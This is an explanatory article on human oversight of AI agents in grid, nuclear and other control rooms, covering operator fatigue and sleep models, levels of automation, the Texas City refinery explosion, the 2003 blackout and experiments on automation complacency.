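# Human oversight of AI agents in control rooms: operator fatigue, automation and accountability

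## What does a control room operator do, and what changes when an AI agent joins?

A control room is where people monitor and steer a plant, a network or an airspace in real time, working in shifts day and night. An operator is the person on shift with authority to act on the process, such as a grid dispatcher, a refinery's board operator, a reactor operator or an air traffic controller. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with or without a person's approval at each step. Such agents can now monitor a process, propose actions and in some cases carry them out. Human oversight here means that an operator follows the agent's work and can refuse, correct or stop it.

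Human oversight of AI agents in control rooms draws on two older fields of research, one on tired shift workers and one on people who supervise automatic machines. It also raises a newer question about who is accountable for a decision that a person and an agent reached together.

### A shift

Most of a shift is uneventful. *Electricity never stops flowing* (Ferraro, 2025) describes four hours of a night at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's extra-high-voltage grid. One of the three people on duty monitored the whole grid and stood ready to order redispatch, which means telling some power stations to generate less and others more so that no line overloads. Another kept generation and consumption in balance from second to second. The third ran the switching, and line engineers on the pylons rely on that person to make sure the wires carry no voltage. Nothing went wrong that night. Thomas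 Marti, one of the specialists, has never in a long career faced what Swissgrid counts as the worst case, when no measures remain available in Switzerland or abroad.

Operators can be busy even when the control room is quiet. Marti recalls that two decades ago Swissgrid needed redispatch about once a year. It now needs redispatch several times a day, mainly because solar and wind output varies so much. In a thesis that draws on interviews and questionnaires, Signe Svensson also found that a more volatile grid has moved transmission operators' work from monitoring towards action.

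*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the same job in North America. Thousands of measurements arrive from the field every few seconds. The operator checks them against rules of thumb, such as whether the power flowing into a substation matches the power flowing out, and makes small corrections, such as switching in a capacitor to raise a low voltage. People still perform most control actions, and they coordinate by voice with field crews and other control centres. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to find out what caused it and whether it is valid, because a broken sensor can set off an alarm just as a failing transformer can. The trade magazine T&D World lists this duty among the operator's daily tasks.

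In the nuclear plants that *The OAPS solution* (2026) describes, one operator usually looks after the reactor and another the turbine. When the grid needs a change in output, the turbine operator sets the new target and the rate of change. Meanwhile, the reactor operator adjusts the boron concentration in the cooling circuit to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within bounds. They normally have several hours' notice, but increasingly they have less, sometimes under 20 minutes, which often leaves time to prepare only one scenario.

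*Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) includes a task analysis that divides the work in the main control room at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, into five tasks. Operators repeat the second through fifth tasks until relief arrives, then help the incoming operators with the first. The new shift therefore gets its first picture of the process partly from people at their most tired. That may be one reason why grid operators use written checklists for handovers, a practice Anderson and colleagues report.

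### The automation that was there already

Control rooms already had plenty of automation before AI agents. The fastest is the protective relay, which measures conditions on a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, without human approval. Engineers try to keep relays from interfering with the operator's work. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the continent's grid reliability standards. The first criterion in its *Determination and Application of Practical Relaying Loadability Ratings* (2008) is that a line's relays must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, which leaves the operator to fix overloads up to that level.

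A remedial action scheme is protection on a larger scale. Brattle's *Remedial Action Schemes RAS to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (2026) gives NERC's definition of it as a scheme that detects predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically takes corrective action, such as tripping a generator or disconnecting customers. An engineer has fixed both the trigger and the response in advance.

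An ordinary control loop continuously measures something, compares it with a target and adjusts, as a thermostat does. On the grid, automatic generation control makes small changes to power stations' output to keep supply and demand in balance.

Advisory software calculates and displays results but does not control equipment. The main advisory tool in grid control rooms is contingency analysis, which calculates how losing a given line, transformer or generator would affect the rest of the grid. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with two parallel lines, each running at 70% of its limit. An operator can quickly estimate that losing one would load the other to about 140% of its limit; the software calculates a more exact figure of 134.8%. NERC's standards require such an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five minutes. For the interconnected grid of the western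 United States, a single run can cover more than 9,000 possible losses.

An AI agent differs from all of these because it chooses an action without a prewritten rule matching each condition to a response. To bring a line back within its limit, an agent might query the measurements, run contingency analysis, try several changes in simulation and settle on one. It might then only display the result, which gives it no more power over the grid than advisory software, or it might send the instruction itself. The word "agent" describes how a system works and doesn't specify how much authority it has.

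### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers called the operator's role supervisory control long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Thomas Sheridan divides the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Automatic generation control leaves most of these tasks to the operator. An agent can take over much of the diagnosing and intervening, but the operator still has to monitor the process and now has to monitor the agent too.

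How much the agent may do alone is a separate choice. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) say the crucial distinction is between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

If the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in the loop. These are adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation that engineers often use. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. So if an operator has nodded off or is on the phone to a power station, the action happens at level six but not at level five.

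Sharma and Pursiainen would let an AI agent act without routine human involvement only in low-risk jobs or ones in which people are physically too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds. They would put a person on the loop for steady running and in the loop for decisions with severe consequences. For crises they add human-in-command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must refer a decision to a person.

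### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Describing a control room's automation stage by stage is more useful than rating it as a whole, because one system can automate some stages more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can make each stage anything from fully manual to fully automatic.

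Grid control rooms automate some stages of work more than others. Software collects the measurements and analyses thousands of contingencies with little human help. A person then decides what to do and often acts by telephone. Automatic generation control, by contrast, automates all four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), but only for one narrow task.

Even at the choosing stage alone, an AI tool can do more or less of the work. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes an assistant for overloaded grids that recommends a remedy, with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for more information or look for an alternative. GridOptions is designed to do less of the choosing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues,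 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the person in the control room, which should make it harder to either follow the tool blindly or ignore it.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier objection that models like this four-stage one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Anderson and colleagues' account of expert operators suggests why. An experienced operator usually recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one action, runs it through mentally and considers another only if the first fails, rather than analysing everything and then comparing alternatives. The stages are still useful as a list of the work that a person or machine has to do, but they are much less reliable as a description of how the operator thinks.

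### A line at 108%, at 4 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a grid operator nine hours into a twelve-hour night shift sees at 4 a.m. that a line rated at 500 megawatts (MW) is carrying 540 MW, or 108% of its rating.

That figure is the normal rating, which PJM, the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, defines in its training slides as a load that equipment can carry for any length of time without damage. The line also has a higher emergency rating, which it can carry only for a limited period; a NERC white paper gives examples from four hours down to 15 minutes. Suppose this line can carry 600 MW for four hours. Under NERC's 150% criterion, its relays must not disconnect it at flows up to about 900 MW, so they won't stop the overload. Meanwhile, the wire heats up and sags. Three sagging lines that touched trees set off the blackout of August 2003. Under PJM's *Manual 03* (2026),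 when the flow is between the normal and emergency ratings, an operator has 15 minutes to reduce it, by redispatch if necessary, but may not cut off customers to do so.

The agent proposes to lower the output of power station A by 75 MW and raise that of station B by the same amount. The flow on the overloaded line changes by two-thirds of any such shift (engineers call this share a power transfer distribution factor), so it would fall by 50 MW, to 490 MW, or 98% of the line's limit. The change would also add 30 MW to a second line, near station B. That line is carrying 380 MW, and the agent's database lists its limit as 450 MW.

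The database is out of date. At 3:20 the second line's owner called to report a damaged fitting, and the operator agreed to a temporary limit of 400 MW and wrote it in the log. (PJM's rules allow such a gap, since its operators can approve an emergency rating change by telephone and the ratings database can be updated by the next business day.) The agent's proposal would therefore relieve the first overload but load the second line to 410 MW, which is over its temporary limit.

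What the operator does next depends on the arrangement.

| Stage | Advice | Approval (in the loop) | Autonomous action (on the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the grid displays and the log as well as the agent's summary | Reads the agent's summary, and the log if something prompts it | Watches a display of what the agent is doing |
| Analysing it | Runs contingency analysis and compares the result with the agent's | Checks the agent's forecast and looks for side effects | Checks the forecast while the change is already under way, if at all |
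| Choosing an action | Weighs the proposal against other remedies and picks one | Approves or rejects the proposal, or asks for another | Makes no choice, except to veto |
| Carrying it out | Rings both power stations | Presses a button, and the agent sends the instructions | Lets the agent's instructions run, or stops and reverses them |

The agent's measurements and calculations could be identical in all three columns, but the operator has a different number of chances to remember the call at 3:20. An operator who only takes advice has to put the remedy together and talk to the people at station B, and any of those steps might bring the damaged fitting to mind. An operator who approves the agent's action has one such chance. When the agent acts autonomously, the operator has to interrupt an action already under way, based on a fact that no screen displays.

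Having the agent only advise isn't necessarily the best choice, because it is the slowest arrangement and demands the most of an operator who has been awake all night. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a person to approve a redispatch, so speed alone wouldn't justify leaving the decision to the agent. But if the operator has fallen behind or fallen asleep, the redispatch won't be approved and the first line will keep heating.

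### The tired checker

Companies want an agent in the control room at 4 a.m. because a tired operator may be slow to notice the overload or work out a remedy. But they also rely on the same tired operator to notice that the agent has the wrong limit for the second line. The agent has changed the operator's task from finding a remedy to finding the flaw in one, and if the agent has been right on every previous night, the operator has had little reason to practise. If the second line fails, the company and the regulator will still ask the operator first to explain why.

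Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that in air traffic management, the people who plan and control flights currently bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that once an organisation delegates decisions to an autonomous system, it becomes less clear how responsibility is divided among the system's designers, its operators, the owners of the infrastructure and the system itself.

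Part of the confusion about accountability comes from equating it with causation or legal liability. The damaged fitting, the stale database entry, the agent's proposal and the operator's approval would all be causes of the second overload, but a fitting can't be held accountable. A shift supervisor who was out of the room might have caused nothing and still have to account for how the shift was staffed. Legal liability is what the law can make somebody pay or suffer. The grid company might owe damages under a contract even if no one on its staff acted unreasonably, and an operator might have to justify the approval to colleagues and managers without facing any legal claim. The agent is one of the causes, but it can't lose a licence or pay a fine, so people or organisations have to answer for what happened, and a list of causes doesn't settle which of them should.

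## How does fatigue impair an operator, and how is it managed?

A grid operator who has to find the flaw in an AI agent's proposal at 4 a.m. may perform badly for any of four reasons, all of which people tend to call fatigue. The operator may have slept too little, be near the nightly low of their body clock, or have watched the same displays for too long without a break. The workload may also be too heavy, or too light to hold their attention.

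Each cause needs its own remedy. Only sleep makes up for lost sleep. But sleep doesn't quickly reset the body clock, so even an operator who slept all afternoon will be less alert at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m. Managers have to keep delicate work out of the early morning or add a second person. A 15-minute break helps an operator who has stared at a screen for an hour, but does little for one who has slept too little for a month. Rest won't help an operator who has too many units to run or almost nothing to do.

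### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982, is the standard account of how lost sleep and the body clock combine. One process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the daily rhythm of the body clock, which strengthens the drive to stay awake by day and weakens it at night. Borbély (2022) recounts in *The two-process model of sleep regulation* that researchers could track sleep pressure through the slow brain waves of deep sleep. These waves are stronger after a night without sleep and fade exponentially as sleep goes on.

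*Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* has the equations in a compact form. Sleep pressure, H, lies between 0 and 1, and time is in hours:

- awake: dH/dt = (1 − H) / 18.2
- asleep: dH/dt = −H / 4.2

So after t hours awake, a person who started at H₀ has a pressure of 1 − (1 − H₀)e^(−t/18.2). After t hours asleep, it is H₀e^(−t/4.2). Pressure climbs quickly in the first hours of the day and more slowly later, and it falls much faster than it rises. Sleepiness, B, also depends on the body clock:

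- B = H − 0.1333x

Here x is the daily rhythm, which runs from about −1 at its lowest to about 1 at its highest.

If the grid operator normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the equations settle into a repeating cycle, with sleep pressure at 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. One morning the operator gets up at 7 as usual, then starts a first 12-hour night shift at 7 p.m. In this example, x is a smooth wave with its low at 6 a.m., roughly where *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) places it for young adults.

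| Time | Hours awake, no nap | Sleep pressure, no nap | Sleepiness, no nap | Sleepiness after a nap from 3 to 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., shift starts | 12 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 11 p.m., usual bedtime | 16 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 4 a.m. | 21 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 7 a.m., shift ends | 24 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Without a nap, sleepiness rises by 0.24 between the usual bedtime and 4 a.m. Of that rise, 0.09 comes from the five extra hours awake and 0.15 from the body clock. A nap reduces sleepiness, but the operator is still sleepier at 4 a.m. than at bedtime on an ordinary day.

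In the full model, a person falls asleep when sleep pressure reaches an upper threshold, which rises and falls with the body clock. With one set of values that Skeldon and Dijk plot, the operator who skipped the nap would reach that threshold at about 12:30 a.m. Staying awake for the remaining six and a half hours of the shift would take what sleep researchers call wake effort.

In this model the first night is the worst, because the operator has been awake since the morning. If the operator then sleeps from 8:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m., sleepiness at 4 a.m. on the second night is 0.77 instead of 0.83.

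Scheduling software can run this kind of calculation across a whole roster. The planner enters the shifts, and the program uses assumed sleep times to score each hour of work, so the planner can compare rosters before anyone works them. The scores predict the average state of a large crew better than the state of one person. The two time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, come from a study of eight healthy people. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that later estimates of the 4.2-hour constant go down to 2.2 hours or less, and thinks some of the spread may reflect real differences between individuals.

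With a constant of 4.2 hours, somebody who sleeps six hours instead of seven and a half wakes with 24% of the bedtime pressure left instead of 17%. With a constant of 2.2 hours, the figures are 7% and 3%, so the short night matters much less. The program also has no data on who drank coffee or who was up all day with a sick child. Some of these errors cancel out across a hundred operators, but not in a prediction for the one operator on duty tonight.

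### Wakefulness compared with alcohol

Fatigue is often compared with alcohol, partly because a sleepiness score means little to a plant manager. In the best-known comparison, *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) kept 40 people awake for 28 hours on one occasion, gave them alcohol on another, and tested their hand-eye coordination every half-hour. After 17 hours awake, participants did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as at 0.10%.

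A later study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau used the same approach with 39 transport and army staff and a wider set of tests. On most of the tests, performance after 17 to 19 hours awake matched performance at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The participants had got up early, so they reached that point between about 10:30 p.m. and just after midnight, when their body clocks were already lowering their alertness. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of long wakefulness and late hours.

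Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, raise two more problems with the earlier comparisons. People improve at a test when they repeat it, which can hide some of the impairment, and the size of the alcohol equivalent depends on the statistic that researchers use to measure the change. The comparison establishes that a night without sleep seriously impairs people, but it isn't precise enough to set a limit at, say, 18 hours awake.

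Studies of real control room staff have found similar results, though the studies are small. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* (Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues, 2016) tested 60 petrochemical shift workers on sustained attention, working memory and reaction time. Most scores were worse at the end of a shift than at the start, on both day and night shifts, and the workers were sleepier on night shifts.

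*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (2023) covers vessel traffic operators, who monitor shipping from shore. Their fatigue, sleepiness and mental workload rose during every shift and rose considerably more at night. But the night shift lasted ten hours and the other shifts seven, so its length may explain part of the difference.

### The strain of watching

An operator can also get worse at a task within half an hour, even when fully rested and in the middle of the day. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in experiments, published in 1948, for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers spent two hours watching a hand move around a blank clock face one step a second, and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter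 in the second, after which the rate barely changed. Psychologists now call this decline in detecting rare signals over a period of monitoring the vigilance decrement. Mackworth could reduce it with amphetamine or, more practically, by giving people half an hour's rest after each half-hour of watching.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people rate watching for signals as demanding. They finish such tasks more distressed and less engaged than they began, and the harder the task, the larger the change. This is evidence against psychologists' long-held assumption that people missed signals because dull tasks made them drowsy. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise attribute the misses to a drain on the mental resources for processing information, not to falling arousal.

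Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out two explanations in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*. Too little work may leave people under-aroused, so their attention drifts, or sustained attention may wear out their capacity for it. Helton and Russell (2015) add that, on the exhaustion theory, sustained attention depletes a specific capacity for attention rather than willpower in general. If that is right, telling operators to try harder won't help much.

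How an operator's job should be designed depends on which explanation is correct. Operators should have more to do while they watch if the cause is boredom, but extra tasks could make things worse if it is exhaustion. A break should help in either case, so it is the safer choice while the cause is uncertain.

Ordinary control room work includes making phone calls and planning switching, so it is more varied than Mackworth's clock test, and his figures probably overstate the decline there. An operator on the loop, who watches an agent do those jobs and waits for a rare mistake, has a task much closer to the clock test. Even an operator who distrusted the agent would miss more signals as the hour went on, so this problem is separate from automation complacency, in which people check too little because the automation has seemed reliable.

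### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report on the accident, is one of the most detailed accounts of tired operators in a control room.

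Liquid had flowed into the tower for three hours while none flowed out. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts, starting at 6 a.m., for 29 days in a row. Because of commuting and family duties, he slept five to six hours a night, though he felt most rested with seven. He rarely took a scheduled break and ate his meals in front of the control board. Three of his colleagues had worked between 31 and 37 days without a day off.

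The CSB used a method from NASA and the US transport accident investigators. Investigators first establish whether the operator had identifiable causes of fatigue, then whether the resulting loss of performance contributed to the accident. The schedule alone was almost enough to establish the first. For the second, the CSB relied on the crew's behavior. Pressure in the tower spiked several times that day, and each time the operators worked to bring it down without working out why it had risen. Tired people often fixate on one part of a problem in this way. The CSB concluded that fatigue "likely contributed" to the accident.

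That caution is justified, because a rested crew might have made the same mistake. A miscalibrated level transmitter gave the false reading, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The board operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in, and his training hadn't covered how to compare the two. He was also running three units, which BP's own assessment put at about 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift under steady conditions, and conditions during a start-up are much less steady. His supervisor, who had left for a family emergency, phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. and suggested a way to relieve the pressure.

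No test can show after an accident whether an operator was fatigued. An editorial in a medical journal, *Fatigue*, notes that investigators can measure alcohol in the blood but have to infer fatigue from how long the person had been awake, their recent schedule, the time of day and the nature of the accident. At Texas City, the explosion came early in the afternoon, about seven hours into a day shift, so the time of day and the hours awake are evidence against fatigue. The case for fatigue rests on weeks of short sleep, along with a heavy workload.

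The CSB calculated the board operator's sleep debt as 43.5 hours, or 1.5 hours a day for 29 days. This total counts missed sleep but doesn't measure how impaired he was. In the two-process equations, a person who sleeps 5.5 hours a night settles into a new pattern within about two days and then gets no worse. Their sleep pressure on waking is 0.19, compared with 0.12 after seven hours of sleep. But the CSB cites research in which performance keeps falling as the debt grows, so a planner who relied on the basic equations alone would underestimate the effect of a month of short nights on an operator.

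### Limits on working hours

BP had no fatigue policy at Texas City. Its contract with the union set minimum weekly hours but no maximum, and no US regulation or industry guideline on fatigue covered refinery workers. Nuclear plants were ahead of refineries on fatigue. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* traces their current rules to a 1999 petition from Barry Quigley, a worker at a Midwestern plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted binding requirements in 2008.

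These rules limit a person to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The limits apply to people whose mistakes could have immediate consequences, such as operators, maintenance staff and guards. An engineer's calculations, by contrast, go through two more people before anyone acts on them. Plants must also give workers regular breaks of at least 34 hours. The Texas City schedule, at 84 hours a week, would have broken the seven-day limit every week.

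But the limits apply only to hours at work, so the grid operator on a first night shift, awake for 21 hours at 4 a.m., would be well within all three.

Days off have been the most contentious part of the nuclear rules. The evidence for requiring them includes a British survey, cited by the CSB, of people who worked consecutive early shifts in nuclear processing, on offshore installations and elsewhere. They reported 30% more fatigue on the third day than on the first, 60% more on the fifth and 75% more on the seventh. They said they needed one day off to recover from three early shifts and two after five.

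The industry nevertheless asked the NRC to drop the minimum number of days off. According to a 2011 NRC notice, the industry argued that the requirement interfered with safe practices, harmed workers' quality of life and conflicted with union agreements. The NRC let plants choose an alternative, a cap of 54 hours a week averaged over up to six weeks. This cap is easier to schedule around, but it allows two weeks of long hours if two lighter weeks follow.

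The NRC now proposes to loosen the rules a little further. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let plants use alternative limits when outside events force staff to stay on site, for up to 60 days according to the law firm Pillsbury. This exception is narrow, and a storm or an epidemic may leave no better choice. Plants would also stop sending the NRC their annual fatigue data, which include how often they waived the limits. That change seems harder to defend, because the waiver data show how often plants let staff work beyond the limits. In July 2026 the NRC extended the period for public comment.

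Refineries took another route. The CSB called on the American Petroleum Institute (API) to develop a fatigue standard, and in 2010 the API published RP 755, a voluntary standard for fatigue risk management. In this approach, a company treats fatigue like any other hazard. It checks rosters before people work them, trains staff to recognise fatigue, collects reports of it and looks for it after incidents. RP 755 also limits hours, but loosely. Its first edition allowed 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts during an outage, about half as many as the Texas City board operator had worked in a row. In 2013 the CSB asked for public comments on its draft evaluation of the industry's response.

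Fatigue risk management can catch problems that a cap on hours misses, such as a new baby keeping a worker awake. But much of it depends on people admitting they are tired. Nuclear workers can declare themselves unfit for duty because of fatigue, but the CSB warns that people judge their own fatigue poorly and are reluctant to admit it. Objective measures could help. *A Field Study of Work Type Influence on Air Traffic Controllers' Fatigue* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the eyelids of 67 controllers covered their pupils immediately before and after a shift. Cameras could in principle take similar measurements while operators work.

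### Breaks, naps and enough people

Short breaks are the best remedy for fatigue from time on task, but they don't make a long shift safe. The CSB cites a study in which people's performance on several tasks at once declined throughout a 12-hour shift, even though they had a 15-minute break every 75 minutes. Many workers still like 12-hour shifts because they get more days off and commute less.

A nap is the only measure available during a shift that reduces sleep pressure. Spain's occupational health institute recommends rest periods and points to the benefits of a nap before fatigue affects performance, but the vessel traffic operators had no scheduled rest on their ten-hour nights. People are often groggy for a while after waking, so someone else has to cover for them during the nap and until the grogginess passes.

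Breaks and naps therefore depend on having a spare qualified person, which Texas City didn't have. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups, but managers brought one in only for certain steps. The Baker Panel, whose 2007 report the CSB cites, found that the refinery's operators and maintenance staff had averaged 27% overtime over the previous four years, and that several people exceeded 68%.

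US air traffic control has the same shortage. Many controllers work a 2-2-1 rotation: two afternoon shifts, then two morning shifts, then a midnight shift, in one week. In April 2024 a panel of three sleep scientists advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to abolish it, as Kate Robards of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports. The panel also recommended 10 to 12 hours off before every shift, and an FAA directive from that month repeats its advice that midnight shifts may need more. They may need more because a controller who goes home to rest before a midnight shift may lie awake for much of the time. Dijk notes that the body clock's drive to stay awake peaks in the evening, not in the afternoon as the original two-process model assumed.

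In July 2024 the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, agreed on 10 hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments, according to AIN's *FAA, Controllers Reach Agreement on Fatigue Mitigation* (2024). The 12-hour break before a midnight shift would have made the 2-2-1 rotation hard to keep, because a controller who finishes a morning shift at 2 p.m. can start again at midnight under a 10-hour rule but not until 2 a.m. under a 12-hour one.

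The FAA has suspended that requirement for 2026, so controllers again need only 10 hours off before a midnight shift. The agency told FLYING that the change makes it easier to staff busy evenings (*FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*). NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) attributes the change to the time it takes to hire and train controllers, and says there is no quick solution. Controllers still get 12 hours off after a midnight shift, which helps them recover but doesn't reduce their fatigue during that shift.

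## Why do people miss the failures of reliable automation?

Even well-rested operators can miss a machine's mistakes. Suppose the overload from the 4 a.m. example happens at 10 a.m. instead, and the operator has slept eight hours. The agent makes the same proposal, which would load the second line to 410 MW. That is under the 450 MW limit in the agent's database but over the 400 MW limit the operator agreed to by phone 40 minutes earlier. Psychologists and engineers have studied for four decades why a rested, competent person might approve the proposal anyway, and much of the reason is that the agent is nearly always right.

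### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about process plants, argues that designers see operators as unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify. Operators keep whatever is left, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Most of this work is watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

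Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. Operators lose skills they no longer use, and they know less about what the process is doing. People who ran plants manually would often come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also takes more skill than normal running does.

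People get worse at monitoring the longer they do it, an effect Mackworth measured and now called the vigilance decrement, so designers add alarms. But then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails, and operators don't pay much attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some plants make operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

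A deeper problem is that the operator can't verify the computer's decisions as they come, because the company installed it to weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it relies on the same human judgement that the company thought too weak for the job.

Bainbridge's conclusion is too sweeping for many control room decisions, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. An operator needs a model of the grid to work out which two power stations to adjust, but can compare 410 MW with a limit of 400 MW at a glance if they know that those are the numbers to compare. The conclusion applies more strongly when an agent adjusts fifty generators at once to satisfy thousands of limits.

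Operators don't always come to trust the machine. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

The usual remedies can also backfire. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the field's own main tools of training, procedures, design and more automation. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which companies train operators to follow written instructions, then count on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation.

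### A quiet afternoon in Ohio

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company, according to the final report (2004) of the US–Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout. The software gave no sign that it had stopped. Operators could still call up measurements from the grid, but nothing flashed or sounded when a measurement changed. Their screens later became slow to refresh as well.

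Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators got no alarm for any of them. Neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator phoned about odd readings, but this information didn't fit the operators' picture of a quiet system, and the operators were slow to act on it. The system had automatically paged the computer support staff about failed servers. They restarted one without finding out that the alarms still weren't working, and they didn't warn the operators. No operator raised the problem with them until 3:42. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

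The operators' mistake was natural. While the alarms worked, a quiet screen was good evidence of a healthy grid. After the alarms stalled, the screen stayed quiet, but that no longer showed whether the grid was healthy. To discover the failure, the operators would have had to check the measurements themselves or trust the callers over their own system.

Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary, and automation that fails obviously. A test signal every few minutes would be enough, since people would notice when it stopped. But better alarms might not have prevented the blackout, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and the regional coordinator's own analysis software was out of service for most of the afternoon.

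### Complacency, bias and a lost picture

Researchers distinguish several ways an operator can miss a failure like the one in the agent's proposal. One is automation complacency. The operator at 10 a.m. has approved the agent's last 300 proposals without finding a fault, and so does not open the log this time.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, instead of other available evidence. This operator does remember the phone call. But the agent's display gives the limit as 450 MW, and the operator assumes somebody has fixed the damaged fitting. Researchers call following bad advice an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because no machine prompted it, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

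Situation awareness is knowing what the process is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator can lose it without trusting the agent at all. If the agent has handled the area around station B all morning, the operator may no longer know how heavily the second line is loaded, and so may not see why the phone call matters.

In practice these problems overlap, since an operator who doesn't check soon loses track of what is happening. But they call for different remedies. Persuading operators to check more would help the one who left the log closed, though it would do little for the one who knew about the lower limit and followed the screen anyway.

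Fatigue makes operators more likely to miss these failures, but rested operators miss them too, because they also have to divide their attention among several tasks.

### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In their main experiment, volunteers spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, where they kept a moving target centred, managed the fuel in several tanks and watched engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic system also watched the gauges and dealt with most of the malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

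Volunteers faced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The automation always caught 14 of them for some volunteers and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Volunteers whose automation was consistent caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They caught almost every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So people missed failures when they had other work because they turned their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, not because the failures were hard to see.

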